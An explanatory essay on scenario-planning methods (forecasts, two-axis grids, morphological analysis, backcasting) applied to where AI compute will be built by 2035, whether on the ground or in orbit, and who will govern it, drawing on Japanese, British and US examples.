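# Scenario planning for where AI compute will be located and who will govern it, five to ten years ahead

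## What is being planned for, and how does a scenario differ from a forecast?

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions about a future that nobody can predict well. Planners write several accounts of how the world could turn out, then check how a proposed plan would fare in each. Military and corporate planners developed it after the Second World War, and governments now use it for AI. Their plans have to cover AI compute, which includes the chips that train and run AI models and the buildings or satellites, power and cooling that keep those chips working.

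In December 2026 Japan's government announced a draft plan to add more than 20 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centre capacity by fiscal 2035 to the country's current 3 to 4 GW, with roughly 30 GW of power infrastructure to support it, according to AsiaOne's *Japan targets 20 GW of new AI data centre capacity by 2035* (2026). Officials were still working out how much public and private money this would take, and most of the chips that would fill the buildings do not exist yet. The plan assumes that companies will want to put compute in Japan in 2035, rather than in Texas, the Gulf or low Earth orbit, and that Japanese law will govern what happens in the data centres. Many other governments are in the same position. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a tracker of national AI projects from the Washington think tank CNAS, shows that governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first three months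 of 2026 than in all of 2024.

AI compute is used for training and inference. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. The difference affects where the chips can be located, because chips in a training run exchange data constantly and need very fast links between them, while inference splits into separate jobs that an operator can spread over many sites. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) assigns training to purpose-built supercomputers and much of the inference to rented cloud capacity.

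Planners measure large amounts of compute by the electrical power it draws, often in gigawatts (billions of watts). A typical AI-focused data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 homes (Space Daily, *A typical AI-focused data centre can consume as much electricity*, 2026), which is roughly a tenth of a gigawatt at the American average of a little over a kilowatt per home. The largest sites now under construction are around 1 GW (Vale, *What if AI data centres were put in space?*, briefing for the European Parliament, 2026), so Japan's target equals about twenty of them. Because each new generation of chips does more computing per watt, twenty gigawatts in 2035 should do far more work than twenty gigawatts today.

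An orbital data centre is a satellite or group of satellites that carries AI chips, runs them on solar power and serves users on the ground. The attraction is near-constant sunlight and no queue for a grid connection. Very small versions already exist. Karen Howard of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimates that orbital sites able to replace large ones on the ground will come in the mid-2030s (reported in Giella, 2026, *Data centers in space*). That is close enough to Japan's target date to complicate planning towards it.

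### One question in four forms

A planner can use a forecast, a sensitivity analysis, a scenario or a stress test to study the possibility that a tenth of new AI compute will be in orbit by 2035, and each method gives a different kind of result.

A forecast is a statement of how likely a defined outcome is by a defined date. Most of the work is in defining the outcome. In a forecast about new compute in orbit in 2035, for example, "new" could cover everything that companies build between now and 2035 or only what enters service during 2035. Here it has the second meaning. "Compute in orbit" also needs a definition, and the rules of a small play-money prediction market, Manifold's *When will there be ≥10GW of data center capacity in space?*, are a fair model. Under those rules, capacity is the power that the computing equipment draws, not the output of the solar panels, space begins at 100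 kilometres, and each facility must run for thirty days without a break. Traders there put the chance of at least 10 GW in orbit by the end of 2035 at 50%.

Professional forecasters disagree with that by a wide margin. ABI Research's *Data Centers in Space* (2026) forecasts just 1.5 GW of orbital compute by 2035. *Space-Based Data Centers* (2026), an analysis by Elbert, Werlé and colleagues for the consultancy BCG, says the technology could work at scale within five to ten years but is unlikely to compete on cost with data centers on the ground.

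The two figures in gigawatts are totals, though, and the question was about a share. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026), a study from the research organisation Forethought, cites a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that demand for data centres of all kinds will reach 171 to 219 GW by 2030, about double today's. That implies additions of a little over 20 GW a year. If the pace held, a tenth of the additions in 2035 would be about 2 GW. On ABI Research's number the answer is no, since even the total in orbit falls short. On the Manifold traders' middle estimate it is quite possibly yes. But the forecast depends as much on how fast companies build on the ground as on the rockets. If they were building three times as fast by then, 10 GW in orbit might not be enough either.

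Parrack and Moorhouse also think it very unlikely that more than a tenth of added capacity will go into orbit in the next few years, but credible that much or even most of it will over the 2030s. The second claim is useful but hardly a forecast in the strict sense, because "credible" could mean 15% or 60%, and nobody could score it afterwards.

In a sensitivity analysis, the planner keeps one model of how the world works and changes an input to see how much the result changes. The obvious input here is launch price, now about $1,500 per kilogram. Parrack and Moorhouse calculate that solar power in orbit would match the cost of today's off-grid power on Earth at a launch price of roughly $250 per kilogram, and undercut every current source on Earth at around $50. This shows the planner that the result is very sensitive to launch price, and over what range. But the analysis leaves out anything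 outside the model, such as the possibility that the one company likely to offer such prices refuses to launch for its rivals, or that regulators cap the number of satellites. The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the British government's manual on these methods, says more generally that forecasters can vary their assumptions between high, medium and low, but only within a fixed view of the overall system, and that over long periods the system itself changes.

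A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future, which planners use to test plans and do not offer as the most likely outcome. Here the planner supposes that the answer is yes and works out what else would have to be true. In the resulting scenario, called orbital build-out, launches are cheap and frequent by 2035, grid queues on Earth have grown longer, and operators have moved a good deal of inference into orbit while keeping training on the ground, where links between chips are faster. Vale puts the payload for a 1 GW orbital data centre at more than 10,000 tons, over three times everything the world launched in 2025. Launching two gigawatts in a single year would therefore take more than six times the 2025 total, so a consistent scenario must also include an enormous launch industry and specify who owns it.

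A planner does not have to say how likely a scenario is. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five AI futures for use across departments, deliberately omits likelihoods. It also omits any response by the British government, because a department cannot learn much by testing its policy against a future in which that policy has already worked.

Once a scenario exists, the planner uses it to stress-test the plan, asking which parts would still make sense if a tenth of new AI compute were in orbit in 2035. In the Government Office for Science's *Policy stress-testing*, a worksheet for running such sessions, groups judge each policy option robust, redundant or in need of modification. The facilitator has to stop them from changing the scenario to make a favourite policy work better. Suppose a group tested Japan's plan against the orbital build-out scenario. New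 power stations would probably be robust, since homes and factories can use the electricity. Priority grid connections for data centres might be redundant. Any law that depends on where data is physically stored would need modification, because a satellite is not in any country's territory.

New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet lists among the limitations of scenarios that people can mistake them for predictions, and a vivid name like "orbital build-out" makes that more likely. People can also mistake projections of current trends for predictions. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* asks what would happen if AI kept scaling up at its present rate until the end of the decade. The question is conditional, but a hurried reader will take the answer as what Epoch expects.

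There is also disagreement about whether scenario planning should use forecasts at all. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the Government Office for Science, maintains that calculating probabilities does not help under deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. That seems too strong for orbital compute, because people can state the outcome precisely and estimate its probability, as the Manifold traders did. A planner would learn something from an estimate that moved from 50% to 10%. The wide gap between 1.5 GW and 10 GW is still good reason not to base a thirty-year investment on any one forecast. Planners also need to consider unlikely outcomes. A one-in-five chance that a new transmission line ends up serving nobody deserves their attention, even though the line will most likely be busy.

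### Why five to ten years ahead

A planner looking five to ten years ahead, to 2031–2036, has to make decisions about chips, which turn over much faster than that, and grid connections, which can take that long or longer. Nvidia, the main chip supplier, releases a new generation every year or two, so operators may replace the equipment in a data centre more than once before 2036. Securing power for a new AI data centre can take five to 15 years in parts of Britain and North America, according to Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026). A developer there who starts at the end of 2026 might switch on at any time from 2031 to 2041.

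Power lines and treaties can last far longer than governments. A transmission line can stand for forty years or more. The Outer Space Treaty, drafted in the 1960s without explicit provisions on data, is still the basic law for satellites. But the government that published the *UK Compute Roadmap* in July 2025, with spending commitments out to 2030, had left office before the end of 2026.

Scenario methods don't fit a five-to-ten-year horizon neatly either. Foresight4Food, a food-systems foresight group, recommends scenarios that follow known turning points, such as elections, for about five years ahead, and broader ones that combine two large uncertainties for 10 to 20 years. Compute planning falls between the two. The Government Office for Science advises officials in its toolkit to look 10 or 20 years ahead or more, yet its own AI scenarios stop four years after publication.

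Scenarios should cover 2031 to 2036 because today's choices about land, grid and law take effect then. A nearer horizon would mostly cover projects that companies have already started. A much later one would need assumptions about AI itself that nobody can defend.

### Decisions before anything is bought

This is also why early decisions deserve more attention than purchases. Pre-procurement decisions open, keep or close options before anyone signs a contract for capacity. Japan and Britain provide examples in which neither government acquires any chips. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japan will den Bau von Rechenzentren mit bevorzugtem Zugang zum Stromnetz beschleunigen* that Japan's government plans to give data centres preferential connection to the grid if they meet certain conditions. It is also preparing measures to steer where they are built, according to Denki Shimbun's *政府、ＤＣ誘致で電源・系統対策強化へ／２千万キロワット超見込む*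 (2026). In Britain, HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) covers electricity bills, local communities, environmental standards, jobs and national security.

Procurement starts when someone commits money to particular machines or to time on them. The *UK Compute Roadmap* includes two clear examples: the purchase of cloud compute for the national AI Research Resource, and up to £750 million for a supercomputer due in Edinburgh in 2027.

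A bad supercomputer purchase costs a lot at once, but the machines would have needed replacing within several years anyway. A grid rule may cost almost nothing to adopt and then determine where compute is located for decades. A ministry can therefore easily scrutinise the purchase but approve the grid rule with little review.

### Six assumptions

Plans for AI compute tend to rest on some of the same beliefs, often without anyone writing them down.

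1. Sites follow power. Developers will build wherever they can get electricity soonest. Koji Naito of the property firm JLL calls power supply the key issue in Japan, AsiaOne reports. Yet most of the country's data centres are around Tokyo, where residents are increasingly resisting new ones, so power cannot be the only thing that draws developers.
2. The United States keeps its lead, both in the compute on its own soil and in the companies that own compute elsewhere.
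3. Chips stay under export control. Washington uses export licences to decide which foreign buyers may have the most advanced AI chips, and planners in other countries assume that it will go on being able and willing to do so.
4. The host state can regulate. The government of the country where a data centre stands can set terms and make them stick. The Treasury's covenant would be pointless otherwise.
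5. Orbit stays marginal. A ministry that plans only for land and grid connections is assuming this, whether or not it has ever discussed satellites.
6. Demand keeps growing. When it published the roadmap, the UK government expected demand for cutting-edge compute to rise 5.7-fold by 2035, and in the roadmap itself officials wrote of a 10,000-fold rise at the frontier of AI by the end of the decade. The figures measure different things, but both go up. Vale adds the caveat that investment in AI might be a bubble.

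An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force planners to change a plan substantially. Which assumptions are load-bearing varies from plan to plan. Japan's target depends heavily on the sixth assumption but could survive the failure of the third. The fourth matters most for a law that licenses data centres.

The first and fifth assumptions are also in tension. If developers go wherever they can get power soonest, and a grid connection takes ten years, cheap launches would draw them to orbit for the same reason they now go to Texas. A planner who holds both assumptions is also assuming either that launches will stay expensive or that grid queues will get shorter, and should know which.

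## How is a set of scenarios built?

To test whether a plan depends on rockets being expensive or grid queues being short, a planner needs a few scenarios in which those assumptions are wrong. Hundreds are possible, but a busy official will read only four or five. Planners usually choose them by taking two large uncertainties, each with two outcomes, and writing a scenario for each of the four combinations. The other common method is to combine a longer list of factors and discard the inconsistent combinations. Planners can then work backwards from the end of a scenario to find the events that would lead there, which is called backcasting.

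### From RAND to Shell

*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces today's standard approach to Herman Kahn and Pierre Wack. Kahn was a strategist at RAND, a think tank that advised the US Air Force. In the 1950s he wrote scenarios to think through how a nuclear war might begin and develop. Wack worked for the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. He and his colleague Edward Newland each led Shell's scenario team at some point during the oil crises, according to Harvard Business Review (2013).

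Until then Shell had planned with forecasts. As Wack recalled in *Scenarios* (1985), the company introduced a six-year planning system in 1965 that suited a world of "more of the same". Then an experimental study of the year 2000 suggested that oil would turn from a buyers' market into a sellers' market. At Shell's French company, Wack tried Kahn's approach on two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether France would open up its oil market. Two outcomes for each gave four futures. They were little help because each suggested an obvious strategy and the strategies conflicted.

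Wack made more progress by looking for what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened but whose effects have not yet arrived. For example, once heavy rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, anyone can predict that the water will reach Benares within the week. At Shell, his team compared each oil exporter's reserves with its ability to spend more oil money usefully, and found that no country had both large reserves and a large capacity to spend. The countries with the most oil to spare would therefore gain by leaving some of it in the ground, just as imports by the United States, Europe and Japan were climbing. The team became sure that prices would jump, though it could not tell when.

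In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers six scenarios. Three included a disruption to the oil supply. The team placed the disruption in 1975, when companies and exporters were due to renegotiate prices, but it came in autumn 1973.

The episode made the method famous, but Wack claimed fairly modest influence for it. He wrote that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios, and that it took the oil embargo to convince managers who still doubted a sharper set in 1973. He also thought six scenarios were far too many, and regretted giving them no proper names. In his second *Scenarios* article (1985), he recalls telling a well-known futurist that another set of six was "impenetrable".

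### Two axes, four stories

Researchers often call the two-axis method standard, though it closely resembles the French exercise that Wack found unhelpful. The Government Office for Science sets out the steps in its toolkit, and the accompanying worksheet, *Scenarios* (2024), fits the main workshop into three hours and twenty minutes.

A group begins with a focal question, such as where the AI compute that enters service in 2035 will be and who will control it. It lists the factors that could affect the answer, usually under political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental headings to avoid missing a category. It then charts each factor by importance and uncertainty. More efficient chips, for example, are important and nearly certain, so they belong in every scenario. The group carries the factors that are both important and uncertain into the next step, and the worksheet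 suggests having at least ten of these.

The group restates each of these as a line between two opposite outcomes. It sorts the lines into two independent categories, such as technological and social, and votes for one line from each. Crossing the two chosen lines produces four quadrants. Participants spend about 15 minutes on each quadrant, noting how the world would differ from today's, and then name it. The worksheet warns them not to reserve the positive name for the future they prefer.

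Suppose a group working on compute votes for launch price and for American export policy on chips and cloud services. It might end up with this grid:

| | Exports wide | Exports restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Launch price stays near $1,500 per kg | Dispersal abroad: companies build wherever they can get power soonest | American concentration: most new compute stays in the United States |
| Launch price falls to $250 per kg or less | Orbital build-out: operators serve much of the world from space | Separate blocs: rival powers build their own systems, some of them in orbit |

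These are four distinct futures, and a minister could remember them after one meeting. But demand for AI is much the same in all four, at whatever level the group happened to expect. Japan could test its 20 GW target against every quadrant without considering what happens if the customers do not come. The group could make demand one of the axes, but the grid would still hold only four futures, so something else would have to be left out. If the axes were demand and launch price, for example, no quadrant would be about rival blocs.

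An axis also hides whatever lies between or beyond its two labels. "Restricted" covers both a world in which Washington decides which countries get advanced chips and one in which it can't, because China supplies half of them. A government aligned with neither country would prepare quite differently for the two.

Workshops do not always use the axes as the manuals intend. van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006), in *Practicing the Scenario-Axes Technique*, followed professional futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research for two years. Three understandings of the axes coexisted there, as a backbone, a scaffold and a foundation, although the axes are supposed to bring people with different views of the future into line. The difference matters in practice because planners who treat the axes as a scaffold can discard them once the scenarios are built, while those who treat them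 as a foundation keep them. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* also finds that planners of the same school interpret the grid in two different ways, and warns that the method is harder than it looks.

### Combining more than two factors

Morphological analysis lets a planner keep all the important factors. The planner gives each factor two or more levels, lists every combination, removes those whose levels contradict each other, and selects a few from the rest. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky founded the method and worked by hand. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) describes the computer-aided version.

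For AI compute, five factors make a manageable example:

- Launch price to low Earth orbit: about $1,500 per kilogram, as now; about $250, where Parrack and Moorhouse put the match with off-grid power on Earth; or $100 and below.
- Wait for grid connections and permits: long or eased.
- Exports of American chips and cloud services: wide; to allies only; or separate supply chains, in which buyers outside the American camp have another source.
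- Demand for AI compute: a shortfall against the capacity that companies have built, steady growth, or very fast growth.
- Foreign acceptance of the registry state's jurisdiction over orbital compute: accepted or disputed. The state of registry is the country that has entered a satellite in its register and so keeps jurisdiction and control over it.

Taking one level from each factor gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 combinations. Nobody wants to read 108 futures, and one more factor with three levels would make it 324. The planner therefore checks pairs of levels instead. If two levels cannot exist together, every combination that contains both goes at once. The number of checks for a pair of factors is the number of levels in one multiplied by the number in the other:

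| | Wait (2) | Exports (3) | Demand (3) | Jurisdiction (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch price (3) | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Wait (2) | | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Exports (3) | | | 9 | 6 |
| Demand (3) | | | | 6 |

The total is 67 checks. A sixth factor with three levels would triple the number of combinations but add only 39 checks. The difference is much greater in larger exercises. By Ritchey's figures, nine factors with four levels each produce 262,144 combinations but require only 576 checks.

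Checking pairs also exposes loose definitions, which is why Ritchey calls the process a "garbage detector". "Wait for grid and permits", for example, needs a location. A long wait in Texas and a long wait in Tokyo push developers in opposite directions, so the group can't judge whether "long" fits with anything else until it specifies where. Here it means the wait in the United States.

### Which pairs to rule out

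Ritchey gives three reasons for crossing out a pair. The levels may contradict each other logically: in a study of Swedish bomb shelters, a policy of building only in the largest cities was incompatible with equal shelter for everyone. They may conflict with what people know about the world, as a strategy of preventing earthquakes does. Or the pair may be possible but bad practice, like giving a fire brigade specialised equipment without the training to use it. The last reason suits a group designing its own policy, but it does not belong in scenarios about what other people will do, because a ministry's disapproval does not make a future less likely.

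Three of the 67 pairs for AI compute look doubtful.

Very fast growth in demand and a shorter wait for a grid connection don't contradict each other, so the pair should stay, although it is the most obvious one to cross out. A group might reject it because more applicants should make the queue longer. But the wait also depends on how quickly officials issue permits and how quickly companies build power stations. Demand could soar while waits fell if the United States sped up both, or if developers generated their own electricity on site, though this would be hard to do.

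The case against combining launches at $100 or less with a demand shortfall is stronger. Launches become that cheap only if rockets fly very often, and orbital data centres are the cargo that would keep them busy. Ritchey advises asking whether the link in each pair is direct, because people new to the method tend to find conflicts everywhere and end up with too few futures. The link here is indirect because it depends on how often rockets fly. Communications satellites or military customers could also keep them flying, and rocket companies might have built their fleets before the AI market weakened. This pair therefore stays too. That future would be uncomfortable for a government that had invested in both power lines and orbital compute.

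The remaining pair is a launch price of $1,500 with disputed jurisdiction. Governments could argue over even a handful of small satellites, but at that price there would be so little compute in orbit that the dispute would hardly change where compute is or who controls it. The 18 combinations that contain this pair are nearly the same as 18 others in which jurisdiction is accepted, so a planner can merge them, although someone drafting a space law would have reason to keep them separate.

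That leaves 90 combinations, which is a small reduction by the usual standard. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, reports that a typical exercise removes 90% or even 99% of combinations. But Ritchey also notes in the 2015 paper that scenarios of the long-term future often keep most of their combinations, because few developments can be safely excluded so far ahead. The checks have made the factors clearer but narrowed the choice only a little. Checking pairs can also miss a conflict that appears only when three levels are combined, so the planner has to read each finalist as a whole.

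### Why plausibility is a poor filter

Keeping only the plausible-sounding candidates among the remaining 90 could discard futures that matter. A stricter group could easily have crossed out all three doubtful pairs, leaving 63 candidates. That would have removed every future in which the United States clears its grid queue during a boom, a possibility that a government hoping to attract data centres from America needs to consider.

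People tend to judge plausibility by what they are used to. In 2005 planners at NASA's Johnson Space Center, the home of American human spaceflight, began preparing scenarios that included private companies and other countries as serious players. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, according to Chermack and colleagues' summary of research by González and Heracleous. At a retreat in 2006 the leaders rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, in which the centre carried on much as before, but in 2020 SpaceX, a private company, flew its first NASA astronauts.

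*Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues, 2016) identifies two main faults in scenario sets. One is conservatism, where every scenario stays close to business as usual. The other is an arbitrary mixture of cautious and extreme scenarios.

An implausible scenario can show planners what their plans rely on. In Wack's 1972 set, the only scenario that did this for Shell's managers was one that a filter for plausibility would have removed. In it, the world found enough oil to avoid any great change. For that to happen, Shell's exploration staff would have had to be lucky in every oil region at once, when they gave each region separately about a 30% chance. Exporters would have had to drain their reserves for money they could not spend. And there could be no war or serious accident, because no spare capacity would remain to cover one. Wack called this the "three-miracles"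 scenario and kept it because many Shell managers were, in effect, already planning for it.

Some filter is still necessary, since a future that contradicts itself cannot be used to test anything. The sensible rule is to exclude what is impossible, keep what is merely unlikely, and then choose the most useful scenarios. This takes judgement, which planners should disclose so that readers can disagree with it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, for instance, leaves out worlds with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more for policy.

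There are more formal ways to choose scenarios. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, check which pairs of outcomes are consistent with each other, then look for scenarios that differ as much as possible. Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, look for diverse scenarios too, but also for ones in which a proposed policy does badly. Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario search*, compared a computer search with two-axis grids, stock scenario types and statistical clustering, and found that the search produced more diverse, plausible and comprehensive sets. However, they had designed the search to score well on those qualities. They also tested it on a simple simulation of how neighbourhoods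 segregate, and no ministry has a comparable simulation of the world's AI compute.

### Five scenarios for AI compute

Simple rules are enough for choosing scenarios by hand. The five in the table follow three rules: each of the 13 levels appears at least once, any two scenarios differ on at least two factors, and each of the six common planning assumptions fails, at least partly, in one of the scenarios. The set is an illustration, and another planner could start from the same 90 combinations and defend a different five.

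| Scenario | Launch price per kg | Wait in the US | Exports | Demand | Jurisdiction in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American concentration | about $1,500 | eased | allies only | very fast | accepted (little effect) |
| Dispersal abroad | about $1,500 | long | wide | steady | accepted (little effect) |
| Separate blocs | about $250 | long | separate supply chains | steady | disputed |
| Orbital build-out | $100 or less | long | wide | very fast | accepted |
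| Demand shortfall | about $1,500 | eased | wide | shortfall | accepted (little effect) |

In the "American concentration" scenario, the United States has sped up permits and grid connections, and developers build there as fast as they can get chips. The US government lets only allies buy the best hardware. Japan qualifies, but the companies it hoped to attract may prefer to build in Texas. One reason to include this scenario is that it reflects the common belief that the American lead will last. Wack found that futures without surprises rarely happen, but that managers reject a set of scenarios if none reflects their own outlook.

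In the "dispersal abroad" scenario, rocket launches are still expensive and data centres in the United States face a long wait for a grid connection. Chips are on sale almost everywhere, so export controls no longer determine who can get them, and developers build in the Gulf, Japan or any other country that can connect them to power within a couple of years. The United States loses its lead in hosting compute, although American companies may own much of what is built elsewhere.

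In the separate-blocs scenario, the United States and China each supply their own partners. Governments choose sites for security and loyalty, even where power is slow to arrive, so the assumption that data centres are built where power is available fails. American export licences have little influence over buyers who have another supplier. At a launch price of $250 per kilogram, both sides can afford some compute in orbit, and each disputes the other's authority over satellites that serve its citizens. The scenario would be just as consistent if each accepted the other's jurisdiction, since rivals can agree on rules for space, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Outer Space Treaty during the Cold War.

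In the orbital build-out scenario, more than a marginal share of AI compute is in orbit. Operators sell inference from space across borders, and foreign governments accept that the state that registers a satellite has jurisdiction over it. A country whose citizens and companies depend on the service may have no data centre on its territory to regulate.

In the demand shortfall scenario, companies have built for growth that did not come, perhaps because customers would not pay or because newer models needed far less computing. Developers withdraw from the American queue, which shortens the wait. Chip makers with unsold stock press for wide exports, and launch prices stay the same because the expected orbital cargo never appeared. Governments that built power lines for data centres have to find other users for them. This scenario had no quadrant in the two-axis grid, and it is the only one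 of the five in which demand growth falls short of planners' expectations.

### Working backwards

Backcasting works out how the world could have reached the 2035 described in a row of that table. In the Government Office for Science's description of the method, a group starts from a future it wants, asks what must have happened just before, and continues back to the present. It puts the events on a timeline and marks the critical ones. It then scores each by whether the group has full, partial or no control over it. For events it controls, the group lists the steps to take now. For the rest, it asks who does have control and what it could influence.

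The same steps work for a future that none of the participants has chosen. Officials in Japan, for example, might apply them to an orbital build-out in which operators launch 2 GW during 2035. Operators would need a launch industry several times the size of today's, and launch prices must have reached $100 by, say, the end of 2034. Before that, perhaps in 2031 or 2032, somebody must have run a large orbital data centre for long enough to persuade customers and lenders. Japan must have decided by about 2030 whether its agencies may send data to satellites under another country's jurisdiction. Japan has no control over the launch price, some influence over the early customers, and full control over its own data rules.

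The planner can also check the timeline against actual prices. To get from $1,500 at the end of 2026 to $100 at the end of 2034, the price must fall by nearly 30% a year, reaching about $390 at the end of 2030. If it is still $1,500 then, it would have to halve roughly every year to reach $100 on schedule.

Backcasting can't help a group choose its scenarios, because it has to start from an end point. It can also make a future look more likely than it is. Each event on the timeline seems reasonable once the group has explained it, but the whole chain may be very improbable, as with the oil discoveries in Wack's three-miracles scenario. A group that has found one path also tends not to look for another.

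The toolkit's shortened version of the exercise offers a partial check. One group works forwards from today while another works backwards from the end point, and for half an hour neither looks at the other's work. If the forward group expects launches to cost $500 in 2034 and the backward group needs them to cost $100, the scenario needs a later date or a reason for the price to fall faster.

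## What decides where on Earth AI compute is built?

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, puts 72% of the compute that buyers have acquired since 2022 there and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The American share is still growing, as the country accounted for 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

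Electricity has the most influence on where developers build next, mainly because of the wait for it and less because of its price. Local politics, network delay, chip supply, subsidies and war also matter, and several of these could change direction well before 2036.

### Where the machines are and who owns them

The national shares come largely from customs records. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so almost every chip crosses a border before anyone installs it. Smuggling makes the count less certain. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips into China with the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China.

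China's share of AI compute also depends on the unit. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share in Epoch's database at around 11% when measured in gigawatts, and assumes it will rise to about 15% by 2031. A country with less efficient chips has a larger share in gigawatts than in computing power.

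Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The share located in the United States is similar, at 72%, but a Microsoft data centre in Ireland counts only towards the ownership share. Epoch AI points out that most developers of the leading models rent their chips, so the companies that own chips are not always the ones using them.

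Other parts of the AI supply chain show the same split between location and ownership. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements. It links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine of them, but only one takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnam shows the reverse pattern, with one element linked to its own firms and four located on its territory. The report adds that neither a company's headquarters nor an activity's location is enough to give a government control.

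AI compute is also distributed differently from data centres in general. In 2024 the United States used about 45% of the world's data-centre electricity, China 25% and Europe 15%, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Huang, Deb and Zareipour (2026) in *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*. China has the buildings and power for AI data centres but lacks advanced chips, which limits its largest sites. Only three of the world's 60 or so biggest AI data centres are Chinese, according to Liang (2026) in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database that relies on satellite images and permits, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has just 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The database covers about 44% of global AI compute, so a count of its sites misses more than half of the total.

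### Power and the wait for it

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, models the finances of a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre in ten countries. The US data centre would be worth about $10 billion over its life. The paper then changes one condition at a time to measure how much of that value is lost.

| Change to the American data centre | Loss of lifetime value |
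|---|---|
| Opens a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State withdraws typical tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opens three months late | $178 million |
| Government puts moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

At full capacity the site would take in nearly $200 million a month, so a year's delay would postpone well over $2 billion of revenue. Most of that money would still arrive eventually, so the loss is about a quarter of it. The loss is probably larger for a company that trains its own models, because a competitor can use the year to build a better model.

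The country rankings follow from this. Before allowing for the war in Iran, the authors estimated that a project took about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, which ranked first, and about 24 in the United States, which ranked second. Germany was the slowest and ranked last. The gaps are small enough that a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If India became a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second. The authors call their conclusions tentative because much of the relevant data is private, and the exact order is less reliable than the finding that a one-year change can alter it.

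The 24-month average mostly reflects places like Texas, and waits elsewhere in the United States can be much longer. In Northern Virginia, which has roughly 13% of the world's operating data-centre capacity, developers wait five to seven years for a grid connection, according to *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Some in Britain wait more than ten. A developer can build a very large data centre in a year or two, but a new transmission line takes four to eight years to permit and build. Spending more on construction doesn't help much when the project is waiting for a line that someone else owns.

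Some developers generate their own power on site, but gas turbine makers have order backlogs of several years. On-site generation also changes which places are cheap. For a site on the grid, Qu and colleagues found that energy accounts for most of the regional differences in construction cost. When the site must also hold a power station, land matters more, adding about $2.11 per watt in the United States. Water also becomes a bigger problem, particularly in dry regions such as West Asia. The remaining way to avoid the wait for a grid connection is to build in space, which depends on launch prices.

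### Local consent

Residents and their representatives can stop a project that has electricity, money and chips. Virginia is the most important test because so much capacity is already there. *Gov. Spanberger Moves to Rein In Virginia's Data Center Boom* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the governor, Abigail Spanberger, proposed ending automatic local approval for any data centre that uses more than 25 MW. That threshold is a quarter of the size of the site in the Carnegie model, so nearly every serious AI project would need individual approval.

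Some legislators thought that too weak. In October Russet Perry, the Democratic state senator for Loudoun County's "data center alley", filed a bill to pause approvals of new data centres (Thompson, 2026, *State Senator Files Legislation for Three-Year Moratorium on New Data Centers*). It would block local approvals and state permits for data centres and related energy infrastructure for three years from July 2027 (Krishnan, 2026, *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium*). Several such bills await the legislative session that opens in January 2027 (Virginia Mercury, 2026, *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session*). None is law yet, and the governor has taken a different approach. Cities have also acted, including Monterey Park in California, which has banned data centres.

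A three-year pause could affect plans for 2035 because it could add to the wait for a grid connection. If the bill passed, and a developer had to join the grid queue in July 2030 and wait as long as developers do now, the power would arrive between mid-2035 and mid-2037. The clause on energy infrastructure could make the wait even longer by delaying the substations and lines needed to shorten the queue.

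### Which work can move

Whether developers can move from Virginia to somewhere with spare power depends on how long users will wait for a signal to travel. Qu and colleagues divide computing work into three groups. About 5%, such as controlling robots in real time, has to run close to the user. About a quarter of AI work can run anywhere and at any hour. The rest can move as long as the answer comes back within 100 milliseconds.

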